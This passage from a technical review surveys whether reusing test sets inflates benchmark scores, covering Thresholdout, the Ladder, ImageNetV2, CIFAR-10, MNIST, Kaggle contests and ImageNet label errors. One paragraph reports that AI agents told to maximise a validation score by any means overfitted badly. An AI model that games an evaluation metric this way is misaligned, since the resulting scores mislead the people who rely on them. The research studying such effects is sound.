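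The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one person. The noise makes the program's answers almost independent of any single record, which makes it hard for an analyst to fit a model to the quirks of particular records.

Let m be the number of questions, B the budget, τ the error that the analyst will tolerate and β the acceptable chance of failure. Leaving out constants and a smaller logarithmic factor, all answers stay within τ of the truth until the budget runs out if the holdout set has at least

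n ≈ √B × ln(m/β) / τ²

records. The number of questions can thus be exponentially large in n, and the analyst can be caught overfitting almost n² times. In the noise experiment, the same analyst got honest answers from Thresholdout. When Dwork and colleagues tied 20 of the measurements to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The missing constants are large, however. As Dwork and colleagues state the theorem, keeping 1,000 answers within five points of the truth with 95% confidence takes about seven million holdout records, even with a budget of one. They did not intend these values for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones that the proof does not cover. The method would also be a poor fit for ImageNet, because large networks often do noticeably better on their training pictures than on new ones, and each such network would use up some of the budget.

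### The Ladder

A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt's remedy, an algorithm called the Ladder, uses this by storing the lowest error it has published. If a new model's error is lower than the stored one by more than a set margin η, the Ladder publishes the new error, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old number, and the entrant learns only that the model was not clearly better.

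This leaves the majority-vote attack with very few lists to combine. Each time a random list sets a record, the next record becomes harder to reach by luck, so k random lists produce only about log(k) records.

The proof again counts the models that an entrant might have submitted. Error cannot fall below zero, so there can be only about 1/η improvements. Everything that the entrant has learned fits into a short list of when the improvements came and what the published values were. There are far fewer such lists than sequences of exact scores, and the union bound over them gives an error of order

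(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

for the best score so far, however cunning the entrant. With 50,000 images and a margin of four points, the theorem keeps the published best score within about ten points of the truth for 10,000 submissions, and within about 11 for a million. If the server returns exact scores, ten points is the guarantee for only 100 submissions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than an error of order √(ln(k)/n).

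A margin of four points would be useless on ImageNet today, where a gain of a single point counts as a good result. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version that computes the margin from the data as s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across images of the difference between the two models' errors. If 1,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet images are classified correctly by exactly one of the two models, the margin is about 32 images, or 0.06 points. Blum and Hardt admit that the statistical test behind this version is a rule of thumb, but it withstood the attack in their simulation. They also used it to rerun a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and the top ten changed by only a few places.

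The Ladder is less reliable when one entrant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Baidu's team used at least 30 accounts on ImageNet.

### Why practice may be safer than the worst case

ImageNet's validation set has neither safeguard. If scores were nevertheless close to true accuracy, something about ordinary research must be holding the error down.

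Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may be running the Ladder without knowing it. Someone who only checks whether a new model is well above the previous best learns no more than the Ladder would have revealed. Assuming that researchers check nothing else is a strong assumption, because people do look at small differences and compare several failed variants to decide what to try next.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether the extra information in exact scores matters, using AI agents in place of human researchers. The agents wrote training code, trained models and asked for feedback on eight tasks, including ImageNet with half of the validation images hidden. Some agents saw exact scores. Others learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far, which is one bit per attempt. On the hidden data, the agents with one-bit feedback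 did as well as the others or slightly better on all eight tasks.

Bertran and colleagues also tried to measure how much of a winning strategy could have come from the test data. One agent compressed each strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A new agent, which had seen no scores, then tried to rebuild the model from the note and the training data. The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. The length of the note matters because it limits how many different notes are possible. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, the formula for models chosen in advance gives an error of about six points on 50,000 images, no matter how many models the first agent tried. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, many overfitted badly, and new agents could not reproduce the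 inflated results from a note.

The agents' prior knowledge limits how far this applies to ImageNet. They already knew which network designs and training methods work well, and the field learned much of that from years of scores on ImageNet's validation images. A note such as "ResNet-50" is short only because the reader knows what it means. The experiment can measure what an agent takes from the test data during its own search, but not what the agent knew at the start.

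Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs, counting how often both models were right or both were wrong on the same image. On average, a pair matched on 85% of the images, whereas models with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes would match on 62%. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%. If the test set happens to contain too many easy images, the scores of such similar models all rise, and no model gains much on the others. A thousand similar models therefore have far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a lucky score. The majority-vote attack works partly because its random lists are unrelated to one another.

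When Mania and colleagues included the 85% in their calculation, the number of models whose scores could all be within one point of their true accuracy rose from 257,397 to roughly a million. It rose to about 100 million when they also assumed that some images are easy enough for every model to get right and that the models err independently on the rest. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that real models break this assumption, but they expect the true number to be even higher.

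These counts are for models chosen in advance. In the adaptive case, all the models that researchers might have built if they had seen different scores must be similar to one another, and nobody can measure that. Some indirect evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Mania and colleagues ran a program on it that used earlier results to guide its search for good network designs. Its 20 best designs matched on 97.6% of the images.

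ImageNet's 1,000 classes also make it harder to attack. The attack resembles the board game Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden row of colours and learns only how many guesses were right. With two classes and 50,000 images, a random list of labels gets 25,000 right, give or take 112. With 1,000 classes it gets 50 right, give or take seven, so the attacker learns very little from a lucky list.

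Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that with m classes, ignoring logarithmic factors, no attack can gain more than about √(k/(mn)) from k submissions. The same gain therefore takes at least m times as many submissions as it would under √(k/n). This bound applies only up to roughly n/m submissions, which is 50 for ImageNet. Beyond that, the limit is about one extra correct image per submission. The best attack they could run efficiently gains only about √k/(m√n), far below this limit. For 10,000 submissions to ImageNet, that is a few hundredths of a percentage point. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how much overfitting is possible for any number of classes.

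All of this assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the labels, but a real one would start from a good model. Feldman and colleagues also tested an attack that started from the probabilities of a ResNet-50 that scored 75.1%. It gained 0.42 points after 5,200 submissions. When it left alone the 40,000 images on which the model was most confident, it gained 1.44 points. When it also chose only between the model's top two guesses for each remaining image, it gained 3.0 points. A good model is already confident about most images and has only a few plausible classes for the rest, so having 1,000 classes protects the test set much less than the theory suggests. Many ImageNet papers claim improvements of less than three points. But the attack took thousands of submissions designed for the purpose, and Feldman and colleagues doubt that a well-meaning researcher would stumble on it.

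### More than one way to be best

The comparison with the Ladder assumes that everyone agrees on what "best" means. Allouah and Duchi (2026) drop this assumption in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, which studies benchmarks that report several scores, such as accuracy on different tasks, and let users weigh them as they please. A model that sets no record on average may still be the best under some weighting, so many more submissions count as improvements, and each improvement reveals something about the test set.

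Allouah and Duchi prove that with a fixed number of scores, the test set has to grow only with log(k), but once the number of scores is around log(k), it has to grow with √k. That is not many scores, since the natural logarithm of a million is about 14, though the theorem does not give the exact multiple of log(k).

They also ran a version of the majority-vote attack on four benchmarks for language models. Each random submission sent each question to one of two existing models, and the final submission combined those that had done well. When the attacker saw an overall score only if it set a new record, the final submission came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. This happened in 95.2% of trials when the attacker instead saw the separate task scores of every submission, unless an earlier one had scored at least as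 well on every task.

Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary research runs into this problem. ImageNet is less exposed than most language benchmarks because papers mainly compete on top-1 accuracy, but it is still somewhat exposed because a network can also claim to be the best for its size or speed. Recht and colleagues found that better ImageNet models stayed ahead on newly collected pictures, which is reassuring about competition for a single score. Allouah and Duchi point out that this finding does not establish whether a test set would remain as reliable when researchers draw on many separate comparisons.

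## New test sets that looked for overfitting, 2018 to 2020

The most direct way to find out whether years of reuse have inflated ImageNet scores is to test the old models on new images. Ideally, a benchmark's makers would collect extra test images, withhold a random subset, and test models on it years later. A model that scored higher on the public images than on the withheld ones, by more than chance would explain, would be overfitted.

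Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for ImageNet. The contest had 100,000 hidden test images, but the organisers had refreshed the validation and test sets in various years, and Recht and colleagues did not regard ImageNet's sets as strict random draws from one source. So they built a new test set, known as ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

### Three reasons for a lower score

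A 152-layer residual network, ResNet-152, scores 78.3% on the old images and 67.0% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues split such a difference into three parts. In terms of accuracy, the sum is

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

where A is the model's true accuracy on all pictures of the old kind and B its true accuracy on all pictures of the new kind.

The adaptivity gap, old score − A, measures how much tuning on the validation set has inflated the score, plus a few tenths of a point from chance in the original draw. The distribution gap, A − B, measures how much harder the new kind of picture is. The sampling gap, B − new score, comes from chance in which new images were drawn. Nobody had used those images to design a model, so the ordinary margin of error applies to this gap. With 10,000 images, that margin is at most one point at 95% confidence and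 two points at 99.99%, far too small to explain an eleven-point drop.

Nobody can separate the other two gaps for a single model, because A and B are unknown, but the gaps should leave different patterns across many models. Reuse should have inflated the scores of later models the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the same images. Harder pictures should lower the scores of early and late models alike.

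### Rebuilding the validation set

The validation images, unlike the training images, come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for the names of each class and initially collected photographs from 11 July 2012 to 11 July 2013, starting the day after the organisers' final data release. They avoided ImageNet's own collection period, though it would have been a closer match in time, because ImageNet might already have used up the good photographs from it. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might rely on a model trained on ImageNet and favour pictures that such models recognise. With extra searches for difficult classes, they gathered 208,145 candidate images.

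Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw the candidates in grids of 48 and ticked those that contained the class in question. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is the picture's selection frequency. Each grid also contained a few pictures from the original validation set, so the same workers judged both kinds. The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 71%.

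Recht and colleagues needed this figure because they could not reproduce the original cut-offs. The ImageNet publications do not list the number of votes each class required, and the workers had changed between 2010 and 2018. The team therefore matched new pictures to old ones by selection frequency, one class at a time. They sorted a class's validation pictures into five bins, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and drew ten new pictures in the same proportions. If 30% of the old pictures were in the 60–80% bin, three of the ten new ones came from that bin. Selection frequencies differ a lot between classes. Nearly all workers selected pictures of African elephants for that class, but many took "nail", the metal fastener, to mean a fingernail.

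Finally, the researchers compared every picture themselves with originals from the same class, and replaced mistakes and near-duplicates for 33 rounds, until nothing more needed changing. In one round, about half of the great white shark pictures showed museum models or statues. The original set had fewer of these, so the researchers replaced some of them with pictures of live sharks. They ran no model on the pictures until the set was final. When they later tested a residual network on the earlier drafts, their reviewing turned out to have raised its accuracy by about four points, so the reviewing could not have caused a drop.

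### Lower scores in the same order

Recht and colleagues tested 67 models, from ones using hand-designed features of the kind common before 2012 to the best networks of 2018. All of them did worse on the new images. The paper reports a drop of 11 to 14 points in top-1 accuracy, and in its full results the 64 convolutional networks lost between 10.3 and 13.6 points. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, close to the contest winner's score in 2013, so the drop was equal to about five years of progress.

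The ranking hardly changed, however. No model moved by more than five places out of 67, and the four best models were still the four best. A straight line predicts the new scores well:

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

For ResNet-152 this gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and the measured score was 67.0%.

| Model | Old images | New images | Predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on the old images) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
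| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 63.3% | 64.3% |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% |

The slope of 1.11 (95% interval 1.07 to 1.19) means that a model ten points ahead on the old images was about eleven points ahead on the new ones. Growing overfitting would have shrunk that lead instead. If three of every ten points that later networks gained came from tuning on those particular 50,000 images, those three points would not carry over to new images, and the slope would be around 0.7. If all the gains came from such tuning, the line would be flat.

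### What the slope cannot exclude

A slope above 1 is compatible with every model overfitting by the same amount. If the first round of tuning in any project added two points and later rounds added nothing, every model would lose the same two points on new images, which would lower the line without making it less steep. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this, and think testing for it would probably require a truly random sample held back from the original collection.

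One of their own checks gives some evidence on whether researchers had overfitted to the validation images. They trained ResNet-50 five more times, holding out a different 50,000 training images each time and training on the validation images instead. Its top-5 accuracy on the held-out images was between 92.55% and 92.62%, compared with 92.5% on the usual validation set. If researchers had fitted the network's design to the validation images, ResNet-50 should have done worse on the held-out images. The check is not decisive, because the training images come partly from other sources and may be slightly easier, and researchers also tune networks to fit the training images.

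Another difficulty is that the slope may not be 1 even without overfitting. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple theory in which every picture has a difficulty and every model a skill, and the chance of a correct answer follows the bell curve. Each accuracy then corresponds to a position on the curve. If the new pictures are all harder by the same amount, every model moves the same distance down. A move of 0.34 standard deviations turns 70% into 57% and 80% into 69%, so a ten-point lead grows to twelve. Real networks followed this pattern almost exactly. VGG-13 fell from 69.9% to 57.1%, and SE-ResNeXt-101, a stronger network, fell from 80.2% to 69.3%.

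So in this range, harder pictures alone would produce a slope of about 1.2, and a small increase in overfitting could go unnoticed. On the bell-curve scale, AlexNet lost 0.32 and PNASNet lost 0.36. Even if overfitting caused the whole difference, it would account for only about 1.5 points of PNASNet's accuracy. The difference is barely larger than the margins of error, and it would also arise if the new pictures varied more in difficulty than the old ones.

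### How much the choice of pictures matters

If overfitting was not the main cause of the drop, the new pictures must have been harder. This was puzzling, because workers had ticked them slightly more often than the originals. To test how much the selection rule could matter, Recht and colleagues drew two more sets of 10,000 pictures from the same candidates.

| Rule for choosing ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
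|---|---|---|---|
| Match the validation set's selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Take pictures that at least 70% of workers ticked | 85% | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Take the ten that workers ticked most often | 93% | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

A score "on ImageNetV2" normally refers to the matched set. The researchers checked the pictures in all three sets by hand and considered the labels correct, though later work found errors in them too. The average score still differs by about 14 points between the easiest set and the hardest, roughly the gap between the weakest convolutional network after AlexNet and the best one in 2018.

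Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap most likely explained the drop, and that models are very sensitive to how strictly people select the pictures. But they had designed the matched set to be as strictly selected as the original, and the models still lost 11.8 points on it.

### Why the matching let harder pictures in

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this loss to the matching. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would tick a picture, and choosing pictures by that estimate introduces a bias, which they illustrate with coins.

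Suppose someone has a few coins with heads on both sides and wants to find coins that behave like them in a large sack of ordinary coins. He tosses each coin in the sack ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About one ordinary coin in a thousand passes. Its record is the same as a two-headed coin's, but in the next ten tosses it will land heads about five times. He has to toss it again to discover the mistake, because he used the first ten tosses to choose it.

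Most of the Flickr candidates are poor pictures of their class, so if seven out of ten workers ticked one, that score is probably too high by chance, and fewer than 70% of people in general would tick it. The validation pictures had already passed ImageNet's own vote years earlier, so the same score for one of them is more likely to be too low. Treating the two as equals therefore puts a harder picture into the new set.

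Engstrom and colleagues work out the size of the effect for a simplified case. They assume that the candidates' true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with an average of α/(α + β). The validation pictures follow the same type of curve with α + 1 in place of α, which moves it upwards. If n workers judge each picture, the true frequencies in the matched set are a mixture of the two curves:

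matched set = n/(n + α + β) × validation set + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × candidates

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so 71% of the mixture is what the researchers wanted and 29% looks like unfiltered search results. If the validation pictures have an average true frequency of 60% and the candidates 50%, the matched set has a true average of 57.1%, although its recorded average is 60%. With 40 workers the unfiltered share falls to 4/44, or 9%, but no number of workers brings it to zero. These values of α and β are illustrative and do not describe ImageNet.

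Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes to measure the real effect. They mixed ImageNetV2's pictures with a sample of the validation pictures and showed each one to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the validation pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2's. In the votes that Recht and colleagues had used for matching, the average for ImageNetV2's pictures had been two points higher than for the validation pictures.

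Both averages were higher than in the earlier experiment, probably because Engstrom and colleagues accepted only workers with good records and included more suitable pictures in each grid. The workers could not tell which set a picture came from, so these changes should have affected both sets about equally. The effect also appears in the original votes. When they repeated the matching with five votes per picture instead of ten, the models' drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noisy votes were the cause.

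They then estimated what the models would score if ImageNetV2's true selection frequencies matched the validation set's, by giving more weight to the pictures that workers ticked more often. When they treated the 40 votes as exact, the average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remained because 40 votes are only a sample. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates the remaining bias by recomputing the result with one vote left out at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. By this last estimate, about eight of the 11.7 points came from harder pictures that the matching had failed to exclude.

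The other 3.6 points may have several causes. The correction does not account for some workers ticking pictures more readily than others. Two generations of workers, possibly with different ideas of what belongs in a class, approved the validation pictures, while only one approved the new pictures. Overfitting may also contribute, as may other differences between the two sets. Reuse has therefore inflated scores by at most about 3.6 points on average, or five at the top of the range, unless the new pictures are easier in some way that nobody has noticed.

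The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. For the models that Engstrom and colleagues tested, the slope was 1.13 before the correction and 1.01 after it, with a margin of error of 0.09. The best estimate is still that gains on the old images carry over in full to the new ones, but a slope of 0.92 is now within the margin. ImageNet accuracy rose by about 26 points from AlexNet to PNASNet, and at that slope about two of those points would not have carried over.

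### CIFAR-10

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had already tried the same experiment on a smaller benchmark. CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 pictures in classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Experiments on it take little compute, so researchers have probably tuned on its test set even more than on ImageNet's.

CIFAR-10's makers had taken its pictures from TinyImages and left many suitable ones unused. The replication could therefore use the same source and the same search words, which matters because the mix of pictures within each class is unusual. For example, the most common keyword among the aeroplanes is "stealth bomber". One researcher chose candidates by following the instructions originally given to CIFAR-10's student labellers, and another removed unclear ones, leaving about 2,000 new pictures.

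The accuracy of typical VGG and residual networks fell from about 93% on the original test set to 85% on the new one. Recht and colleagues published a larger comparison of 34 models in 2019, in which each additional percentage point of accuracy on the original set corresponded to about 1.69 points on the new one. The weakest model fell from 83.3% to 67.9%, and the model that was best on both sets fell from 98.4% to 95.5%.

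How strongly the steep slope counts against overfitting depends on how one measures the loss. The best model lost 3 points and the weakest lost 15. In relative terms the best model lost more, since its errors nearly tripled while the weakest model's errors only doubled. On the bell-curve scale the two losses are almost the same, 0.45 and 0.50, as one would expect if the new pictures were harder for every model and tuning had little to do with the loss.

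Other checks led to the same conclusion. If researchers had fitted a network's settings to the old test pictures, choosing new settings should recover much of the loss. Recht and colleagues tried this with a VGG network, and the best settings they found raised its score on the new pictures only from 85.3% to 85.8%. They did not find out what made the new pictures harder. Networks that they trained to tell old test pictures from new ones were right at most 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nine graduate students did about equally well on the pictures from each set that were hardest for models.

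### MNIST's recovered digits

Testing on the 50,000 MNIST digits that Yadav and Bottou recovered is close to the ideal experiment, because these digits come from the same preparation as the 10,000 standard test digits. To recover them, Yadav and Bottou had to recreate the original image processing, which they first checked on the standard digits. LeNet-5 misclassified 0.82% of the originals and 0.81% of the recreated versions, so the recreated processing made almost no difference.

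The two groups of digits still do not match exactly. Only 48 Census Bureau employees wrote nearly half of the standard test digits, although these digits are very clean and cause few errors.

| Method | Error on the standard 10,000 digits | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Simple network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
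| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Three networks combined | 0.24% | 0.32% |

The nearest-neighbour method gives a digit the most common label among the three training digits that resemble it most. It has almost nothing to tune, yet it lost 0.24 points, about as much as LeNet-5. This suggests that the standard digits are a little easier, and that tuning explains at most part of the loss. Only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 change order in the table, and their scores are within each other's margins of error on both sets.

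Yadav and Bottou also explain why reusing a test set should distort rankings less than scores. In their example of two models with 200 and 170 errors, the better model's lead remains statistically valid even if it is one of 4,545 such comparisons. By contrast, after only 50 experiments, the margin of error around the weaker model's 2% error rate is half a percentage point, too wide to separate the two models. These figures assume that researchers chose the experiments in advance, so they understate the risk to both rankings and scores, but the advantage of comparing models on the same images should remain.

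### Kaggle contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the need to find matching images by using data from Kaggle contests. Kaggle divides a contest's test items into a public and a private part, usually at random. Entrants submit answers for all of them but see only their public score until the contest ends, when the private score decides the winner. With a random split, a systematic difference between the two scores points to overfitting rather than to harder items in one part.

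The study covers 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average public score was within two points of the average private score, and it was lower about as often as it was higher. Overfitting would have made it consistently higher. Five contests had larger gaps, and all five had some defect. The organisers of one confirmed problems with how they had split the items. In another, the roughly 4,000 test items came from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part of the test set had only 90 to 209 items.

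Roelofs and colleagues then looked for smaller effects among the top tenth of submissions, where tuning should matter most. In a contest to predict which insurance policy customers would buy, their public scores were about one point too high. In a speech recognition contest, the public scores were too low.

They also calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as each one observed. In most of the biggest contests, large gaps were more common than chance would predict. They were most common in the top tenth and least common among the teams' first submissions, which is the pattern mild overfitting would produce. With nearly 200,000 test items, though, even a tiny gap is unlikely to arise by chance, and submissions built with the same software tend to deviate together.

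Individual entrants can overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle physics contest in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It placed first on the public leaderboard but eighth in the final ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) treats gaps between public and private scores as a clear sign of overfitting, and warns about relying on fixed test sets. But part of its evidence comes from the contests with the largest gaps, which are not a basis for estimating how common the problem is. Roelofs and colleagues add that a fall in rank alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because many entries have nearly equal scores and chance can reorder them.

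They suggest at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable protection against overfitting, and ImageNet's validation set has 50,000. But researchers have used ImageNet for much longer than a Kaggle contest lasts, and Kaggle entrants know that a hidden test set will decide the result. Since 2017, ImageNet researchers have had no such reason to avoid tuning their models to the validation set.

### Is ImageNet overfitted through reuse?

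The best networks were far ahead of AlexNet on pictures that nobody had tuned them on, so the progress on ImageNet up to 2018 was not mostly an artefact of tuning on one test set. The results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST make it unlikely that this was peculiar to ImageNet, and the Kaggle contests extend the finding to other kinds of data and models.

Reuse may still have made ImageNet scores a few points too high, since it could account for some of the 3.6 points that Engstrom and colleagues could not explain. This would matter to anyone who takes 83% as a model's true accuracy, but much less when comparing models with clearly different scores.

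The ranking is less informative about networks with nearly equal scores. The four best networks in Recht and colleagues' test were within 0.4 points of one another on the old images. On the new ones they were within about 0.1 points, and the network that had been fourth was narrowly first. With only 10,000 new images, the test is too small to show whether the original order reflected real differences, tuning or luck. The stability of the ranking across 67 models therefore does little to support a claim to a record by 0.2 points.

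The choice of pictures affected scores far more than reuse of the test set can have. Changing the selection rule moved the average score by 14 points, while overfitting can account for at most about five after the correction by Engstrom and colleagues. Yadav and Bottou similarly concluded from MNIST that a change in the data is much more dangerous than overuse of a suitable test set. These experiments cannot rule out that overfitting has grown since, because they predate later tuning.

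## Errors and ambiguities in the labels, 2020 and 2021

Recht and colleagues labelled the pictures in ImageNetV2 much as ImageNet's makers had labelled the originals. If that procedure produces faulty labels, both sets have the same kinds of faults, and a model that has learned to reproduce them will do well on both.

In 2020 and 2021, several groups collected new labels for ImageNet's existing images. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) had already reported that the accuracy of convolutional networks on ImageNet was "vastly underestimated", because many answers counted as errors were valid. The newer studies confirmed this and also found that part of the best models' accuracy came from predicting which of several valid labels ImageNet happened to use.

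### Three faults

Many pictures contain several objects but have only one label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph labelled "hammer" that also contains a screwdriver, a power drill and a carpenter's kit. The labelled object may even be in the background. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) shows a picture labelled "picket fence" in which a groom, a suit, a bow tie and a gown are in front of the fence.

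Other labels are wrong, though they looked plausible to a worker who saw no alternative. Beyer and colleagues found a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". A worker asked only whether a feathery object is a quill may well say yes, but would probably choose "feather boa" if that label were also shown.

Finally, some classes cannot be separated. ImageNet's "sunglasses" and "sunglass" classes both contain pictures of sunglasses. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, traced the duplicate to WordNet, which defines a sunglass as a convex lens for starting fires with sunlight. That meaning was lost when the dataset was built. "Laptop" and "notebook" are another such pair, and Tsipras and colleagues found that the workers' instructions for the two classes had overlapping Wikipedia links. The organisers had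 also meant to avoid classes that contain one another, but "tusker" covers any animal with visible tusks, and therefore most pictures of African elephants.

These faults affect scores in different ways. A model loses a point for naming the screwdriver in the hammer picture or for correctly naming the feather boa, and it gains a point for mistaking the boa for a quill. Even a model that recognizes sunglasses perfectly can only guess which of the two labels will be marked correct, unless the two sets of pictures differ in some other way.

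### How common the faults are

Tsipras and colleagues measured label errors and ambiguities in 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. For each image, they collected the top five predictions from each of ten models and added the ImageNet label, which gave about 14 labels per image. Up to nine workers then answered ImageNet's original yes-or-no question for each label, whether the image contains an object of that class. For nearly 40% of the images, workers said yes to some other label at least as often as to ImageNet's. They often accepted as many as ten classes for an image in which they saw only one object.

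New workers saw the most likely labels side by side for the 6,761 images where a second label seemed possible. They chose one label for each object and identified the main object. They accepted far fewer labels than the earlier workers had, so much of the earlier confusion came from how the question was asked. Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 contained objects from several classes. In 650 of these, most workers chose something other than the ImageNet label as the main object.

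Models' top-1 accuracy was over ten points lower on images with several objects than on images with one. The gap almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues used multi-label accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it names any of the objects. Most of the additional "errors" therefore correctly named another object in the image.

Top-5 accuracy was meant to avoid penalizing a model for naming an object that is in the picture but isn't the labeled one. However, when a recent model is wrong under top-1 and right under top-5, its first guess names another object in the picture only about 20% of the time. In most other cases, top-5 probably counts a real mistake as correct.

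The results were worse for overlapping classes, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle". On several such pairs, even the best networks scored below 40%, and no network did much better than chance at telling the two classes apart.

### The ReaL labels

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the full validation set. They also used models to suggest labels, since nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind. For every picture, they collected the top prediction from each of 19 models, plus any other label that a model gave an unusually high score. Together with the original labels, this gave an average of 13 suggested labels per picture, too many for people to check.

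To shorten the list, five computer vision experts labelled 256 pictures, and the researchers tried every combination of models to find a small group that missed few of the experts' labels. They settled on six models, which proposed 97.1% of the labels the experts considered correct, with an average of 7.4 proposals per picture. Only 28.3% of the proposals were correct, so people still had to select the right ones.

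All six models agreed with the original label on 25,111 pictures, and the researchers kept those labels without checking them further. They sent the other 24,889 pictures to human raters. Raters saw one picture at a time, with up to eight proposed labels, and judged each label separately. They answered "yes" if they were 95% sure the object was there, "no" if they were 95% sure it wasn't, and "maybe" otherwise. Five raters judged each proposed label.

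Because some raters are more careful than others, the researchers combined the five answers using Dawid and Skene's 1979 method instead of taking a simple majority. The method estimates how often each rater errs and gives more weight to the reliable ones. For pictures of animals, the researchers counted the original label as a sixth vote, because ImageNet's animal labels often come from websites run by experts.

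This procedure produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The researchers dropped the remaining 3,163 pictures, for which no label passed. ReaL accuracy is the share of the 46,837 pictures for which a model's top prediction is one of the accepted labels.

The new labels might favour the six models that proposed candidates, because a label that none of them proposed could be included only if it was the original ImageNet label. However, Noisy Student, which was not one of the six, achieved the highest ReaL accuracy of any single model.

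Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, object that ReaL accuracy checks only the first guess, so a model gets full marks for naming one of five objects in an image. Beyer and colleagues had also looked at second and third guesses. These were much less accurate than first guesses, but they improved as first guesses improved, so a stricter measure would probably have ranked the models in much the same order.

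### Smaller gains on the new labels

| | Accuracy on the original labels | ReaL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.36% | 62.88% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10% | 82.94% |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.60% | 87.56% |
| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% |
| Noisy Student | 88.38% | 90.55% |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.02% |

All the models score higher on ReaL, which is a more forgiving measure, but the difference shrinks as models improve. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both sets of labels. From NASNet-A Large to Noisy Student, it rose by 5.8 points on the original labels and only 3.0 on ReaL. Noisy Student is 0.8 points ahead of BiT-L on the original labels and level with it on ReaL.

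Beyer and colleagues sorted their models by accuracy on the original labels and fitted a line to each half. A one-point gain on the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on ReaL in the weaker half, but only 0.51 points in the stronger half. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Better recognition should raise accuracy on ReaL at least as much as on the original labels, because ReaL accepts every valid answer. A model can gain on the original labels alone by switching from one valid label to the one ImageNet uses, or by starting to give the ImageNet label where that label is wrong. Given the slope of 0.51, such changes account for about half of the stronger models' gains on the original labels.

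Errors in ReaL could explain some of the flattening. Beyer and colleagues consider their labels no better than the original ones for closely related animals, which non-experts cannot tell apart. If a network got better at distinguishing dog breeds, its ReaL score might therefore not fully reflect the improvement.

Shankar and colleagues found no such flattening. Three of them studied ImageNet's classes for months, then reviewed all 182,597 different answers that 72 models had given for 40,683 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the ImageNet images. Multi-label accuracy was typically 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy, and the relation between the two was almost perfectly linear. But the 72 models date from 2012 to 2018, and the strongest models in Beyer and colleagues' study appeared later. The two studies' results are compatible if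 the original labels were a good guide until about 2018 and then became a worse one. Shankar and colleagues warned that the linear relation might not last.

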